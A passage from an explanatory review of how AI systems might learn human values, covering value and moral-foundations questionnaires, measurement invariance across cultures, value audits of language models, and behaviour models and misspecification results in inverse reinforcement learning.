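| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| On the border of the last two groups | Hedonism | Pleasure |

The values form a circle. A single act can often serve two neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Moving abroad for a new job, for instance, may serve both stimulation and self-direction but reduce security. Neighbouring values blend into each other, so researchers can divide the circle as finely as they need. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into nineteen values. It splits benevolence into caring for people and being dependable, for example, and adds humility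 and "face", the wish to protect one's public image.

If the values form a circle rather than a plain list, a trait that goes with one value should correlate steadily less with the others in both directions around the circle. Religious people, for instance, tend to score highest on tradition and lowest on hedonism. A learner can use this pattern to treat evidence that the woman with the household robot cares about tradition as weak evidence that she also cares about conformity and cares less about novelty.

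Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract words such as "equality" and "wealth". It worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling. Its successor, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes a person in a sentence and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. One portrait for hedonism reads "It is important to her to have a good time". The latest version has 57 portraits, three for each of the nineteen values, and answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

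Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers often subtract a person's average over all 57 portraits from her average for each value. Suppose the woman averages 4.2 overall, 5.0 on caring and 3.9 on hedonism. Her centred scores are +0.8 for caring and −0.3 for hedonism. The negative score means that pleasure matters less to her than most of the other values do. It doesn't mean that she dislikes pleasure, since 3.9 is close to "moderately like me".

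*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) reports the largest test of this version, using answers from 53,472 people in 32 languages. In the pooled data, the nineteen values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order. Each group's two-dimensional map also resembled the pooled map. The resemblance was close in all 49 groups on one dimension and in 40 on the other.

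The three portraits for a value should draw similar answers from the same person. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when the answers agree perfectly. Schwartz and Cieciuch found an average alpha of 0.70, which for three portraits corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between answers. They set a threshold of 0.60, which fifteen of the values passed in at least 41 groups. Humility passed in only four groups and averaged 0.47, so a learner should put little weight on a single person's humility score.

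People in many groups also did not clearly separate achievement, control over people and control over resources. The theory's model of these three values met the strictest fit criterion in only 22 groups. The researchers made it fit everywhere by adjusting it after they saw where it failed, but a fit obtained this way is weaker evidence than a fit on the first test. The fit was worse in poorer countries, and the researchers suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less to people who are struggling to get by.

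In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China. The values generally formed the expected circle, although several were out of position. Humility again had an alpha of 0.47. Most of the participants who gave their age were under 18, so the results apply more to Chinese schoolchildren than to adults.

Schwartz's theory also leaves out some values because it is meant to include only universal ones. In 1992, Schwartz considered making spirituality a separate value but dropped it because it had no consistent meaning across cultures. Spirituality may be the value that matters most to a nun, but an AI that learned to use only the values in Schwartz's circle would have to describe her life in terms of tradition and benevolence.

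### Moral foundations

Schwartz's questionnaire covers topics ranging from wealth to the environment. *Moral foundations theory*, which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, deals only with what people consider right and wrong. It began with five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, each has evolutionary roots, and cultures build on them in different ways.

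The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored questions. Half ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether somebody suffered, is to judging right and wrong. The other half ask how much people agree with moral statements. Jesse Graham and colleagues tested it in 2011 on more than 34,000 people, most of them visitors to a research website.

Researchers disagree about whether the five foundations appear everywhere. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a test of the Dutch translations, reviews the disagreement. Iurino and Saucier could not reproduce the five groups of answers across 27 countries. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reported finding the five groups in 30 societies with a short version of the same questionnaire. They also found that particular questions were more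 closely tied to their foundation in some cultures than in others. People in different cultures may therefore have the same five concerns, even though the questions do not measure them equally well everywhere.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with a version that splits fairness into equality, which favours equal shares, and proportionality, which favours rewards in line with contributions. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The split matters to a value learner because two people who both care strongly about fairness may disagree about how to divide a bonus between a hard worker and a lazy one. The new questionnaire has 36 questions, six for each moral foundation. The team developed it with 3,360 people in five populations and tested it on 3,902 people in another 19. It performed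 well on the whole, and in a third study it predicted related attitudes better than the original did.

Those 3,902 people came from 19 populations, about 205 from each, which is few for judging how a 36-question inventory behaves in any one country. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) also quotes the researchers' warning that they reached only people educated enough to answer online. *The immorality of too much money*, a later study of attitudes to wealth in 20 nations, gives some independent evidence on reliability. In Argentina, for example, reliability (alpha) was 0.86 for care but 0.68 for purity. Translations also take time to test. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is only a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people.

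### Three psychological needs

*Self-determination theory*, by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that everyone needs three things to do well: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (feeling close to others). Its questionnaires ask how far a person's life satisfies these needs. They do not ask how important the needs are to her, so the scores mean something different from those of the other two inventories:

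| Inventory | Typical question | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Is this person like you? | The value ranks high among her goals |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Does this statement describe you? | The concern is prominent in her moral judgements |
| Need satisfaction scales | Do you feel free to choose what you do? | Her life currently meets the need |

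Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) gave a 24-question version to 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each need predicted well-being in all four countries, whether or not people said they wanted more of it. This fits the claim that these are needs rather than tastes.

This makes need satisfaction a useful check on a learner's target. Suppose the woman ranks achievement first, and the robot helps her to work every evening until she stops seeing her friends. Her values questionnaire would not show the problem, but her relatedness score would fall. The evidence is weakened, though, because the same people reported both their needs and their well-being at one sitting, so a good mood could have raised both.

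### How stable the scores are and what they predict

A score is of little use to a learner if it changes from one month to the next. Graham and colleagues gave the original moral foundations questionnaire to 123 students twice, about five weeks apart. The two sets of scores correlated at between 0.68 (for fairness) and 0.82 (for purity). With a correlation of 0.7, students who first score one standard deviation above the mean will average 0.7 standard deviations above it the second time, and any one of them can easily be anywhere from 0 to 1.4 above it.

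Evidence on whether scores stay stable over longer periods is mixed. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people's rankings relative to one another on Schwartz's values stayed much the same. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) found that moral foundations scores varied substantially over time, and that changes in them explained little of the change in political attitudes. A robot that used either inventory should treat a score as an estimate with a wide margin of error and repeat the questions from time to time.

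Values also predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. Anat Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with how often they acted in ways that express those values, as reported by the people themselves, their partners or their peers. The link was strong for tradition and stimulation, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and slight for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. The researchers suggest that social pressure explains the difference. Nearly everyone helps their friends, for example, so helping is weak evidence of how much a person values benevolence.

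In an earlier experiment by Schwartz, 90 Israeli students chose how to divide money with a partner. Cooperative choices correlated at roughly 0.4 with valuing benevolence and −0.4 with valuing power. Correlations of that size are respectable for psychology, but each value accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the students' choices. A learner that predicted the woman's choices from her questionnaire alone would often be wrong.

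### When equal scores do not mean equal values

*Construct validity* is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. A hedonism score has construct validity if it rises with how much people value pleasure, correlates with other measures of hedonism, and does not mainly reflect something else, such as a habit of agreeing with questions. The circular pattern and the links with behaviour are evidence for the construct validity of Schwartz's questionnaire.

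An inventory can be valid within each of two groups and still give misleading comparisons between them. The usual model of an answer x to one question is

x = τ + λη + ε

Here η is how strongly the person holds the value, λ is how much the answer rises with it, τ is how readily people agree with the question whatever they value, and ε is chance. *Measurement invariance* means that these numbers are the same in every group. Researchers test it in steps:

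- *Configural* invariance requires the same questions to go with the same values in every group.
- *Metric* invariance also requires the same λ, so that correlations between a value and something else are comparable.
- *Scalar* invariance also requires the same τ, so that average scores are comparable.

Suppose two countries prize pleasure equally, with η at 3.0 in both. In the second country, the translator rendered "have a good time" with a phrase that also covers a quiet evening with the family, and people agree with it more readily. With λ = 1, chance averaged out and τ = 0 everywhere except for that question, where it is 1.2, the average answers are:

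| | "Have a good time" | Second question | Third question | Hedonism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Country B | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

A learner that took the scores at face value would conclude that people in country B care more about pleasure. If people in both countries scored 3.2 on personal security, which includes health, the learner would rank health above pleasure in country A and below it in country B. A robot that started from these averages would serve soup in country A and cake in country B, even though people in both countries want the same thing. Surveying more people would only make the mistake look more certain. With 10,000 people in each country and a standard deviation of 1, the 0.4 gap in pleasure scores is about 28 times its standard error. Subtracting each person's overall average does not help much either, because one unusual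 answer out of 57 raises that average by only 0.02.

A researcher could find the fault in this case because only one of the three questions differs between the countries. But if people in country B rated their agreement 0.4 higher on all three questions, perhaps because denying an interest in pleasure sounds gloomy there, no analysis of the three answers could distinguish them from people who value pleasure more. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem in behaviour, and here too a designer needs other evidence, such as how people in the two countries spend their evenings.

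Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance across the 49 groups for most values, but the evidence was weakest for achievement and power. They did not find scalar invariance for any part of the circle. For the self-transcendence values, a fit index (1 is perfect) fell from 0.953 to 0.947 when they required equal loadings (λ), and to 0.877 when they also required equal intercepts (τ). They allowed a drop of about 0.01 at each step. Researchers had already met the same problem in the European Social Survey, which used a 21-question version of the questionnaire. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers could separate only seven values in earlier analyses of that survey, and even those lacked scalar invariance.

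Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against comparing averages across groups, but hold that metric invariance is enough for comparing *hierarchies*, the order in which each group ranks its values. The two-country example gives a reason to doubt this, because a hierarchy is also built from averages. In their data, hedonism typically ranks ninth of the nineteen values, with a centred score of 0.23, and an extra 0.38 from one badly translated question would lift it to third.

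Large differences between values are safer to rely on. Caring for close others typically scores 0.79 and dominance over people −1.40, and no plausible quirk of translation would reverse their order. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) also reports a broadly similar order of values in most of the 82 countries it covers. A designer can rely on the top and bottom of the list but should not draw conclusions from the middle. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the stability of society ranked first in China but typically seventh across the 49 groups. The Chinese participants may care about it more, or the translated questions may be easier to agree with.

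Designers whose users come from only a few countries may be better able to compare them. An earlier study of eight Westernised countries found full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values in most of the countries. A developer can test for invariance among its own users before comparing them, using only their answers and standard software.

### Inventories inside AI systems

AI researchers use inventories as labels for text, as dimensions along which to steer a model, and as rubrics for scoring what it writes. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, combine all three. They take their categories from Schwartz's values, moral foundations theory, and two lists of duties and rights. The system works as follows:

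1. Seven language models vote on which value each text in a large collection expresses, working from broad categories down to narrow ones. People settle the cases that the models cannot. One of the texts, about a boy who wants to impress his parents in a baseball game, has the label "achievement".
2. The researchers train a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts expressing related values end up close together.
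3. For each value, language models compare about 10,000 texts, usually two at a time, and pick the one that supports the value more. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a score from −10 to 10 for each text. With two texts at a time it is the Bradley–Terry model, the one that developers use for human comparisons of chatbot answers.
4. To score a new piece of writing, another language model ranks it among five texts whose scores are already known. It does this three times with different texts, and the system works out the score that best fits the rankings.
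5. To steer a model, the researchers tell it to answer as somebody who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, or they show it sample texts of the right strength.

Step 3 relies on comparisons because models disagree when they assign scores directly. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, for 48% of the texts at least one model rated the text as supporting the value and another rated it as opposing the value. Ranking reduced this to 29%, which is still high for such a basic judgment. When 25 people chose between pairs of texts, their choices matched the database about 85% of the time.

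Kim and colleagues steered ten models towards 32 values. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a lot, whether told to adopt a value or reject it. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted much less, and barely at all when told to reject benevolence or universalism. When the researchers set five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" dominated the answer, and those the model was supposed to reject mostly just became less prominent. This is a problem for a value learner. If the woman cares a great deal about her independence and moderately about four other things, a model steered this way may write as if she cared only about independence.

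The researchers also tested whether value profiles help a model to predict opinions. They built a profile for each of 22 groups of Americans, defined by features such as religion or income, from 5% of the answers in a collection of opinion surveys. They then asked models to predict each group's most common answer:

| Model | Accuracy given only the group's name | Accuracy with the value profile |
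|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4 | 56.8% | 59.1% |

The paper highlights a larger gain, from 44.5% to 57.4% for Phi-4 on religious groups, but that case is unusually good. For regional groups, Phi-4 and GLM-4 became less accurate. The comparison also favours the profiles because they, unlike the group's name, draw on some of the group's real answers. The improvement may therefore come from having more information about the group. To find out whether Schwartz's categories help, the researchers would have to give a model the same 5% of answers without converting them into values.

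The scores are also limited in what they can show when values conflict. The database scores each value separately, and Kim and colleagues say that scores for different values are not on a common scale, so a text with 7 for benevolence and 5 for security does not necessarily favour benevolence. The scores can show that an answer reflects the woman's concern for her sister and for her own safety, but not which of the two the answer puts first.

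### Giving the questionnaire to a model

Developers also use value theories to audit their models. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight models, mostly small and cheap ones, choose between pairs of Schwartz's ten values. Lee combined each of the 45 pairs with seven fields (such as medicine and defence), three levels of severity and three time limits, and tried five versions of each combination, giving 14,175 dilemmas per model.

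Four models chose universalism most often, and four chose security most often. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism in 92% of the dilemmas that offered it and power in 5%. Hedonism or power came last for every model. The models made the same choice in all five versions of a dilemma only 57% to 69% of the time. These figures can be consistent with fairly stable choices, because a model that randomly departed from its usual choice in one version out of ten would make the same choice in all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

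The rankings are less informative than they look, because each model wrote its own dilemmas. To set security against pleasure, one model may write about a bomb threat that interrupts a party, where almost anyone would choose security, while another might write a gentler conflict. The study therefore does not separate a model's preferences from the kind of stories it tends to write. It is also a working paper by a single author, and it attributes one of the models, Xiaomi's MiMo, to the wrong company.

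Every study of this kind has a deeper problem. Researchers validated Schwartz's theory on people, by showing that those who value tradition also tend to value conformity, and that people's scores correlate with their behavior. Neither result necessarily holds for a language model. A model has no body to protect or give pleasure to, so when it picks security over hedonism, the choice probably reflects what it would recommend to people rather than its own values. Its training data may also include the questionnaire and many discussions of it.

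Evidence from personality tests suggests that the concern is justified. Florian Dorner and colleagues (2023) found that language models often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. When the researchers prompted models to play different characters, the answers did not fall into the groups that human answers form. Newer models may well do better, but their developers would have to show it. They could test whether a model's scores agree across differently worded questions, and whether the scores predict what the model does during tasks in which nobody has mentioned values.

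A value learner should get its estimate of the woman's values from her, because even a valid measurement of a model's values would not measure people's values. A questionnaire given to the model is useful for checking whether the model's own leanings are distorting that estimate.

### From a ranking to a decision

The main objection to inventories is that a ranking of abstract values does not determine what to do in a particular situation. A woman may put benevolence above achievement, but her robot still has to decide whether to interrupt her work when her sister calls. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, give a psychological reason for this, drawing on research suggesting that moral judgements depend on who acts, what they do, who suffers and who is judging. For example, people judge breaking a vase by accident differently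 from smashing it in anger, even though the damage is the same.

They conclude that a function U(s′), which scores only the outcome s′, cannot match human judgements. They propose instead U_x(s, a, s′), the score that a particular person x gives to moving from situation s to outcome s′ by way of action a. A list of ten or nineteen weights contains far less information than this function. They acknowledge, however, that nobody could ask people to score every possible action in every situation.

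Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a particular situation can differ from their general ones and suggests changing the instructions to ask about values at work or in the family. This produces a ranking for each setting, which helps but still doesn't give an answer for each case.

The best reply to the objection is that a ranking reduces the number of questions the robot needs to ask. Suppose the woman keeps declining dinner with her sister, and there are four possible explanations: she wants to get ahead at work, she is worried about money, she finds the evenings dull, or the two have quarrelled. If the robot treats these as equally likely and asks about them one by one, it needs 2.25 questions on average. If it uses her scores on achievement and security to give the explanations probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and asks about the likeliest first, the average falls to 1.6.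 As long as the robot does ask, misleading scores add only one or two questions.

The reply is convincing when the inventory supplies a vocabulary and a starting estimate. It fails when the inventory defines the target, because the robot then acts on the ranking and has nothing left to search for. It also fails when two important values are almost equally important. For example, when the woman has to choose between her colleague's shift and her sick mother, being dependable conflicts with caring for someone close. These are the two halves of benevolence, next to each other on the circle, and they typically score 0.73 and 0.79 in the 49 groups, so the robot still has to ask her.

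## Modelling the mistakes people make

The household robot can learn from an inventory that the woman cares about pleasure, health and her sister, but it has to watch what she does to learn how she trades them off. People often act against their own values because they give in to temptation, misjudge risks or fail to think ahead. If the robot misinterprets these mistakes, it will weight her values wrongly, so its model of her behaviour matters as much as its list of her values.

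### The noisy-rational model

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three behaviour models that IRL researchers use most. The simplest assumes people always choose the best action. The second, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes they choose better actions more often, so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The third assumes people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which leads to a formula similar to the second model's.

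Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person in state s takes action a is

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the sum covers every available action b. The noise parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the best action. With β = 1 and two options, she picks the better one 73% of the time if its Q is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its Q is higher by 3. For two options, the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model of human comparisons.

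Economists use this formula too, but explain the noise differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* surveys their models, in which the person always makes the best choice and her behaviour looks random only because she knows things the observer does not. Suppose the woman skips her cake on two evenings. The robot could reasonably offer her cake if these were slips, but should leave her alone if she had toothache.

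According to the same survey, the largest published application of IRL is probably one in which Google researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Choosing a route is a favourable case, because drivers rarely have to resist temptation. In other settings the standard models fit less well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that people are sensitive to risk and give the immediate future more weight than the usual discounting formula allows. It also cites a study that found detectable differences between human behaviour and data generated from the standard models.

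### Four ways to interpret a smoker's choices

Suppose a man smokes on 8 evenings out of 10. Let u be the net value of smoking to him, where not smoking has value 0. With β = 1, the noisy-rational model gives e^u / (e^u + 1) = 0.8, so u = ln 4, or about 1.39. Under this model, smoking is good for him on balance, and his two evenings without a cigarette were mistakes.

Now suppose he gives any later consequence half its weight. If the pleasure is worth 3 and the delayed harm is h, he chooses as if smoking were worth 3 − h/2. Setting this equal to 1.39 gives a harm of about 3.23. When the harm counts in full, smoking leaves him worse off by about 0.23.

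He might also have a false belief about the harm, or plan only as far as bedtime on some evenings. With the pleasure still at 3, each of these assumptions fits the same ten evenings:

| Assumption about the man | Harm | Net value of smoking | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He weighs everything correctly but sometimes slips | 1.61 | +1.39 | None of the tests below changes his choices |
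| He feels later consequences at half weight | 3.23 | −0.23 | If he has to decide in the morning, he chooses to smoke that evening 47% of the time |
| He believes the harm is half what it really is | 3.23 | −0.23 | Once he learns the true harm, he smokes on 44% of evenings |
| On half of all evenings he ignores the next day | 2.39 | +0.61 | If something reminds him of the next day, he smokes on 65% of evenings |

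The morning test works because the pleasure and the harm are both still in the future, so he gives both half weight and smoking seems slightly worse than not smoking. Twenty mornings would usually be enough to distinguish 47% from 80%. In practice, a person may have several of these biases at once, in which case no single test will separate them.

The pleasure of 3 is also an assumption. If it were 2.5, the half-weight model would imply a harm of 2.23 and a net benefit of 0.27. Whether smoking is good or bad for the man would then depend on how much he enjoys it, which the robot cannot infer from his evening choices. The robot could ask him to rate his enjoyment, or find out how much he would pay for a harmless cigarette.

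Even perfect tests would not show which figure is his true value. Suppose the morning test confirms that he gives later harm half weight. Then +1.39 correctly describes how he weighs smoking in the evening, and −0.23 the balance when the harm counts in full. To call −0.23 his true value, a designer must also assume that harm matters equally whenever it happens. Many smokers would agree, but a man who would rather enjoy his evenings than live to ninety might not. The false-belief case needs a less controversial assumption, since hardly anyone wants to act on a factual mistake.

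### How much damage a small error can do

No behaviour model will ever be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values.

A *STARC distance* measures the gap between two reward functions. The calculation first removes differences that have no effect on how the functions rank policies. It then scales what remains of each function to the same size and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5 they are roughly unrelated, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about this far apart. A small distance guarantees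 that an agent pursuing one function loses little as measured by the other.

One theorem shows that if the learner assumes a discount factor γ even slightly different from the person's own, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This holds for all three standard behaviour models in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The result is troubling because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

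Skalse and Abate explain the theorem with a choice between going straight to a destination and making a detour on the way. Suppose the detour brings a reward of 90 now and a cost of 100 at the next step. A person with γ = 0.89 values it at 90 − 89 = 1 and acts accordingly. The learner assumes γ = 0.91 and looks for rewards that would make the detour worth 1 at that rate. The second row of this table fits perfectly, although it is the exact opposite of the truth:

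| Reward function | Now | Next step | Value at γ = 0.89 | Value at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +90 | −100 | +1 | −1 |
| Learned | −90 | +100 | −1 | +1 |

Many other reward functions would fit as well, but nothing in the person's behaviour rules this one out.

A similar theorem covers mistakes about how the world works. Suppose a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of 1 for every rightward move, straight or diagonal, averages 1 per step, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. A learner who wrongly believes that the ground is firm cannot tell from the person's behaviour which reward function is correct, yet on firm ground the best direction under one function is the opposite of the best direction under the other.

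A third theorem shows that tiny changes in behaviour can correspond to opposite reward functions. Someone who smokes on 51 evenings in 100 seems to like smoking slightly, while someone who smokes on 49 seems to dislike it slightly. This case is less alarming than a STARC distance of 1 suggests, because a mistake about either person's preference would do them little harm. But Skalse and Abate show that excluding reward functions below a certain size does not remove the problem.

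Some errors do no harm. A wrong noise parameter changes the scale of the learned rewards but not how they rank policies. With β = 2 instead of 1, the smoker's estimated net benefit is 0.69 instead of 1.39, but smoking still ranks first. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's earlier result that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still find the best policies if people take the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their other choices. The smoker who feels harm at half weight does not meet this condition, because his most common choice is bad for him when the harm counts in full.

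The sensitivity theorems describe the worst case. One pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the learner would come close to the truth for nearly all others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and outline how to study the probability of a large error, but they do not estimate it for real people. In the detour example, the reversal happens only when the rewards are about a hundred times larger than the difference they produce. If the designer knew that neither reward could exceed 5 in size, the learned value at γ = 0.89 could not fall below 0.9, and the detour would still look worthwhile. Such a limit helps only if the person's real rewards fall within it.

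Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2022) identified conditions under which error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to error in the behaviour model. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has established whether those conditions usually hold. Designers therefore have reason to check a learned reward function carefully, but not to assume that every small error in the behaviour model is disastrous.

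### Building known biases into the model

Researchers can improve a behaviour model by adding biases that psychologists have documented. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their simulated agents could have false beliefs and could discount hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, waiting one step halves the reward's value, but extending a wait from ten steps to eleven reduces it by only about 8%. This explains why someone can sincerely plan to resist temptation next week and then give in when the time comes.

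The agents walked through a small town with several places to eat, including a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. Each place gave an immediate pleasure and a delayed benefit or harm. A *naive* agent heads for the café by the shortest route, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation on the way. A *sophisticated* agent expects to be tempted and takes a longer route. The program used Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting. It could treat a long detour as evidence that the agent wanted to avoid doughnuts, whereas a noisy-rational model would have to treat the detour as a random mistake.

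Evans and his colleagues also asked people to explain similar choices, and the participants too mentioned temptation and ignorance. This is good evidence that the program interprets behaviour much as people do. But the characters were fictional, so the experiment could not test whether either interpretation matched anyone's real preferences.

A designer can read and dispute each assumption in a hand-built model. The main weakness of such models is that they cover too little. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that real people show many biases at once, including some that nobody has modelled yet. In simulations, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021) found that a wrong behaviour model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves, even if it remains imperfect. They also found that a biased person can reveal more than a perfectly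 rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. For example, a perfectly rational man who benefits from smoking would smoke every evening, whether the benefit was 0.1 or 10. If he instead made mistakes, but fewer of them when the benefit was larger, how often he smoked would indicate the size of the benefit.

### Learning biases from examples

A designer could try to learn people's biases from data instead of listing them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They simulated people on a grid who planned with biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. One of their methods trains a neural network to predict behaviour from a reward function, using examples where both are known. To infer a new person's reward function, the method keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards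 until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did.

Shah and colleagues found that learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, their network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with knowledge about human biases.

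Schwarzer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving out the planning model. Their method, *supervised reward inference*, trains one network to summarise a set of demonstrations and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary. On Shah and colleagues' grid, with 5,000 training examples, it recovered nearly all the available reward for every type of simulated person. It did at least as well as the older method in every condition.

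They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. In one experiment the demonstrations were gestures. The arm reached towards where an object should go but never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

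The method needs a great deal of data for harder tasks. When demonstrations circled the wrong spot, the results depended strongly on how many examples the network had:

| Training data | Distance closed when reaching | Distance closed when picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 known rewards each | 50% | 2% |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 known rewards each | 81% | 50% |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 known rewards each | 93% | 78% |

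Most failures occurred where the data did not cover every region the policy might explore. The inferred reward function could then give high scores to the wrong regions, and the policy learned to exploit them.

All the demonstrations came from programs, and the simulator supplied the true rewards. For real people, somebody has to provide those rewards, and doing so again requires a normative assumption. If developers label smokers' choices with what the smokers say they want on reflection, the network will learn to predict reflective wishes, but if the labels come from momentary pleasure, it will learn to predict that instead. Schwarzer and colleagues list learning from estimated rewards as an open problem.

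They also prove that, with unlimited data and a powerful enough network, the method approaches the best possible average result, assuming that the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use. An average can still mislead when the same behaviour has different causes. Suppose that half the people who smoke on 8 evenings in 10 gain 1.39 from it and half lose 0.23. The method would estimate a benefit of 0.58 for each of them, and a system that acted on this would supply cigarettes to the half who are worse off. It would need other evidence to tell the two groups apart, such as what they choose in the morning.

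### People who are still learning

Most behaviour models assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, but people often have to find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film recommender whose user is still trying out genres. If she settles on thrillers every night, she may dislike everything else or enjoy all films equally, so knowing that her choices improve over time is not enough to work out how she ranks the other genres.

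If she is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of her own enjoyment steadily get more accurate, the observer can work out the ranking by counting her choices. Suppose she has watched thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, the observer takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the three logarithms. This gives scores of 0.83 for thrillers, 0.14 for comedies and −0.96 for documentaries.

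Her early experiments distort these scores, but their influence fades as she watches more films. If she learns quickly enough, the observer's average error falls roughly with the square root of the number of films, so halving it takes about four times as many. The guarantee weakens if she rarely chooses some genres. The paper contains no experiments, and it assumes that she has fixed tastes to discover, although some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them.

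### How far ahead people look

The standard models also assume that people plan over an unlimited future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people plan less far ahead under time pressure, and that they may stop considering an option once they foresee a large loss. Its method learns one reward function and several policies that add up the rewards over different numbers of steps. Another network then estimates which mixture of these policies best matches what people do in each situation.

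Kim and colleagues tested it on 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who drove a simulated car on a busy highway. In road layouts and traffic scenarios that they had kept out of training, its most likely prediction was right more often than that of a standard IRL method:

| Task | Standard method | With variable foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 54.9% | 64.7% |
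| Overtaking on the highway | 62.9% | 71.8% |

These are substantial gains on real human behaviour, so the study complements work on simulated people. However, the reward function was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so the better predictions came without a markedly different account of what people wanted. A mixture of policies is also more flexible than a single policy, so it might predict better even if people do not plan in this way. Measures of the inferred planning depth correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which gives the planning model some independent support. Modelling the smoker would require a much longer horizon, because the highway model looked at most 4.8 seconds ahead and the harm from smoking can take decades.

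### Models trained on psychology experiments

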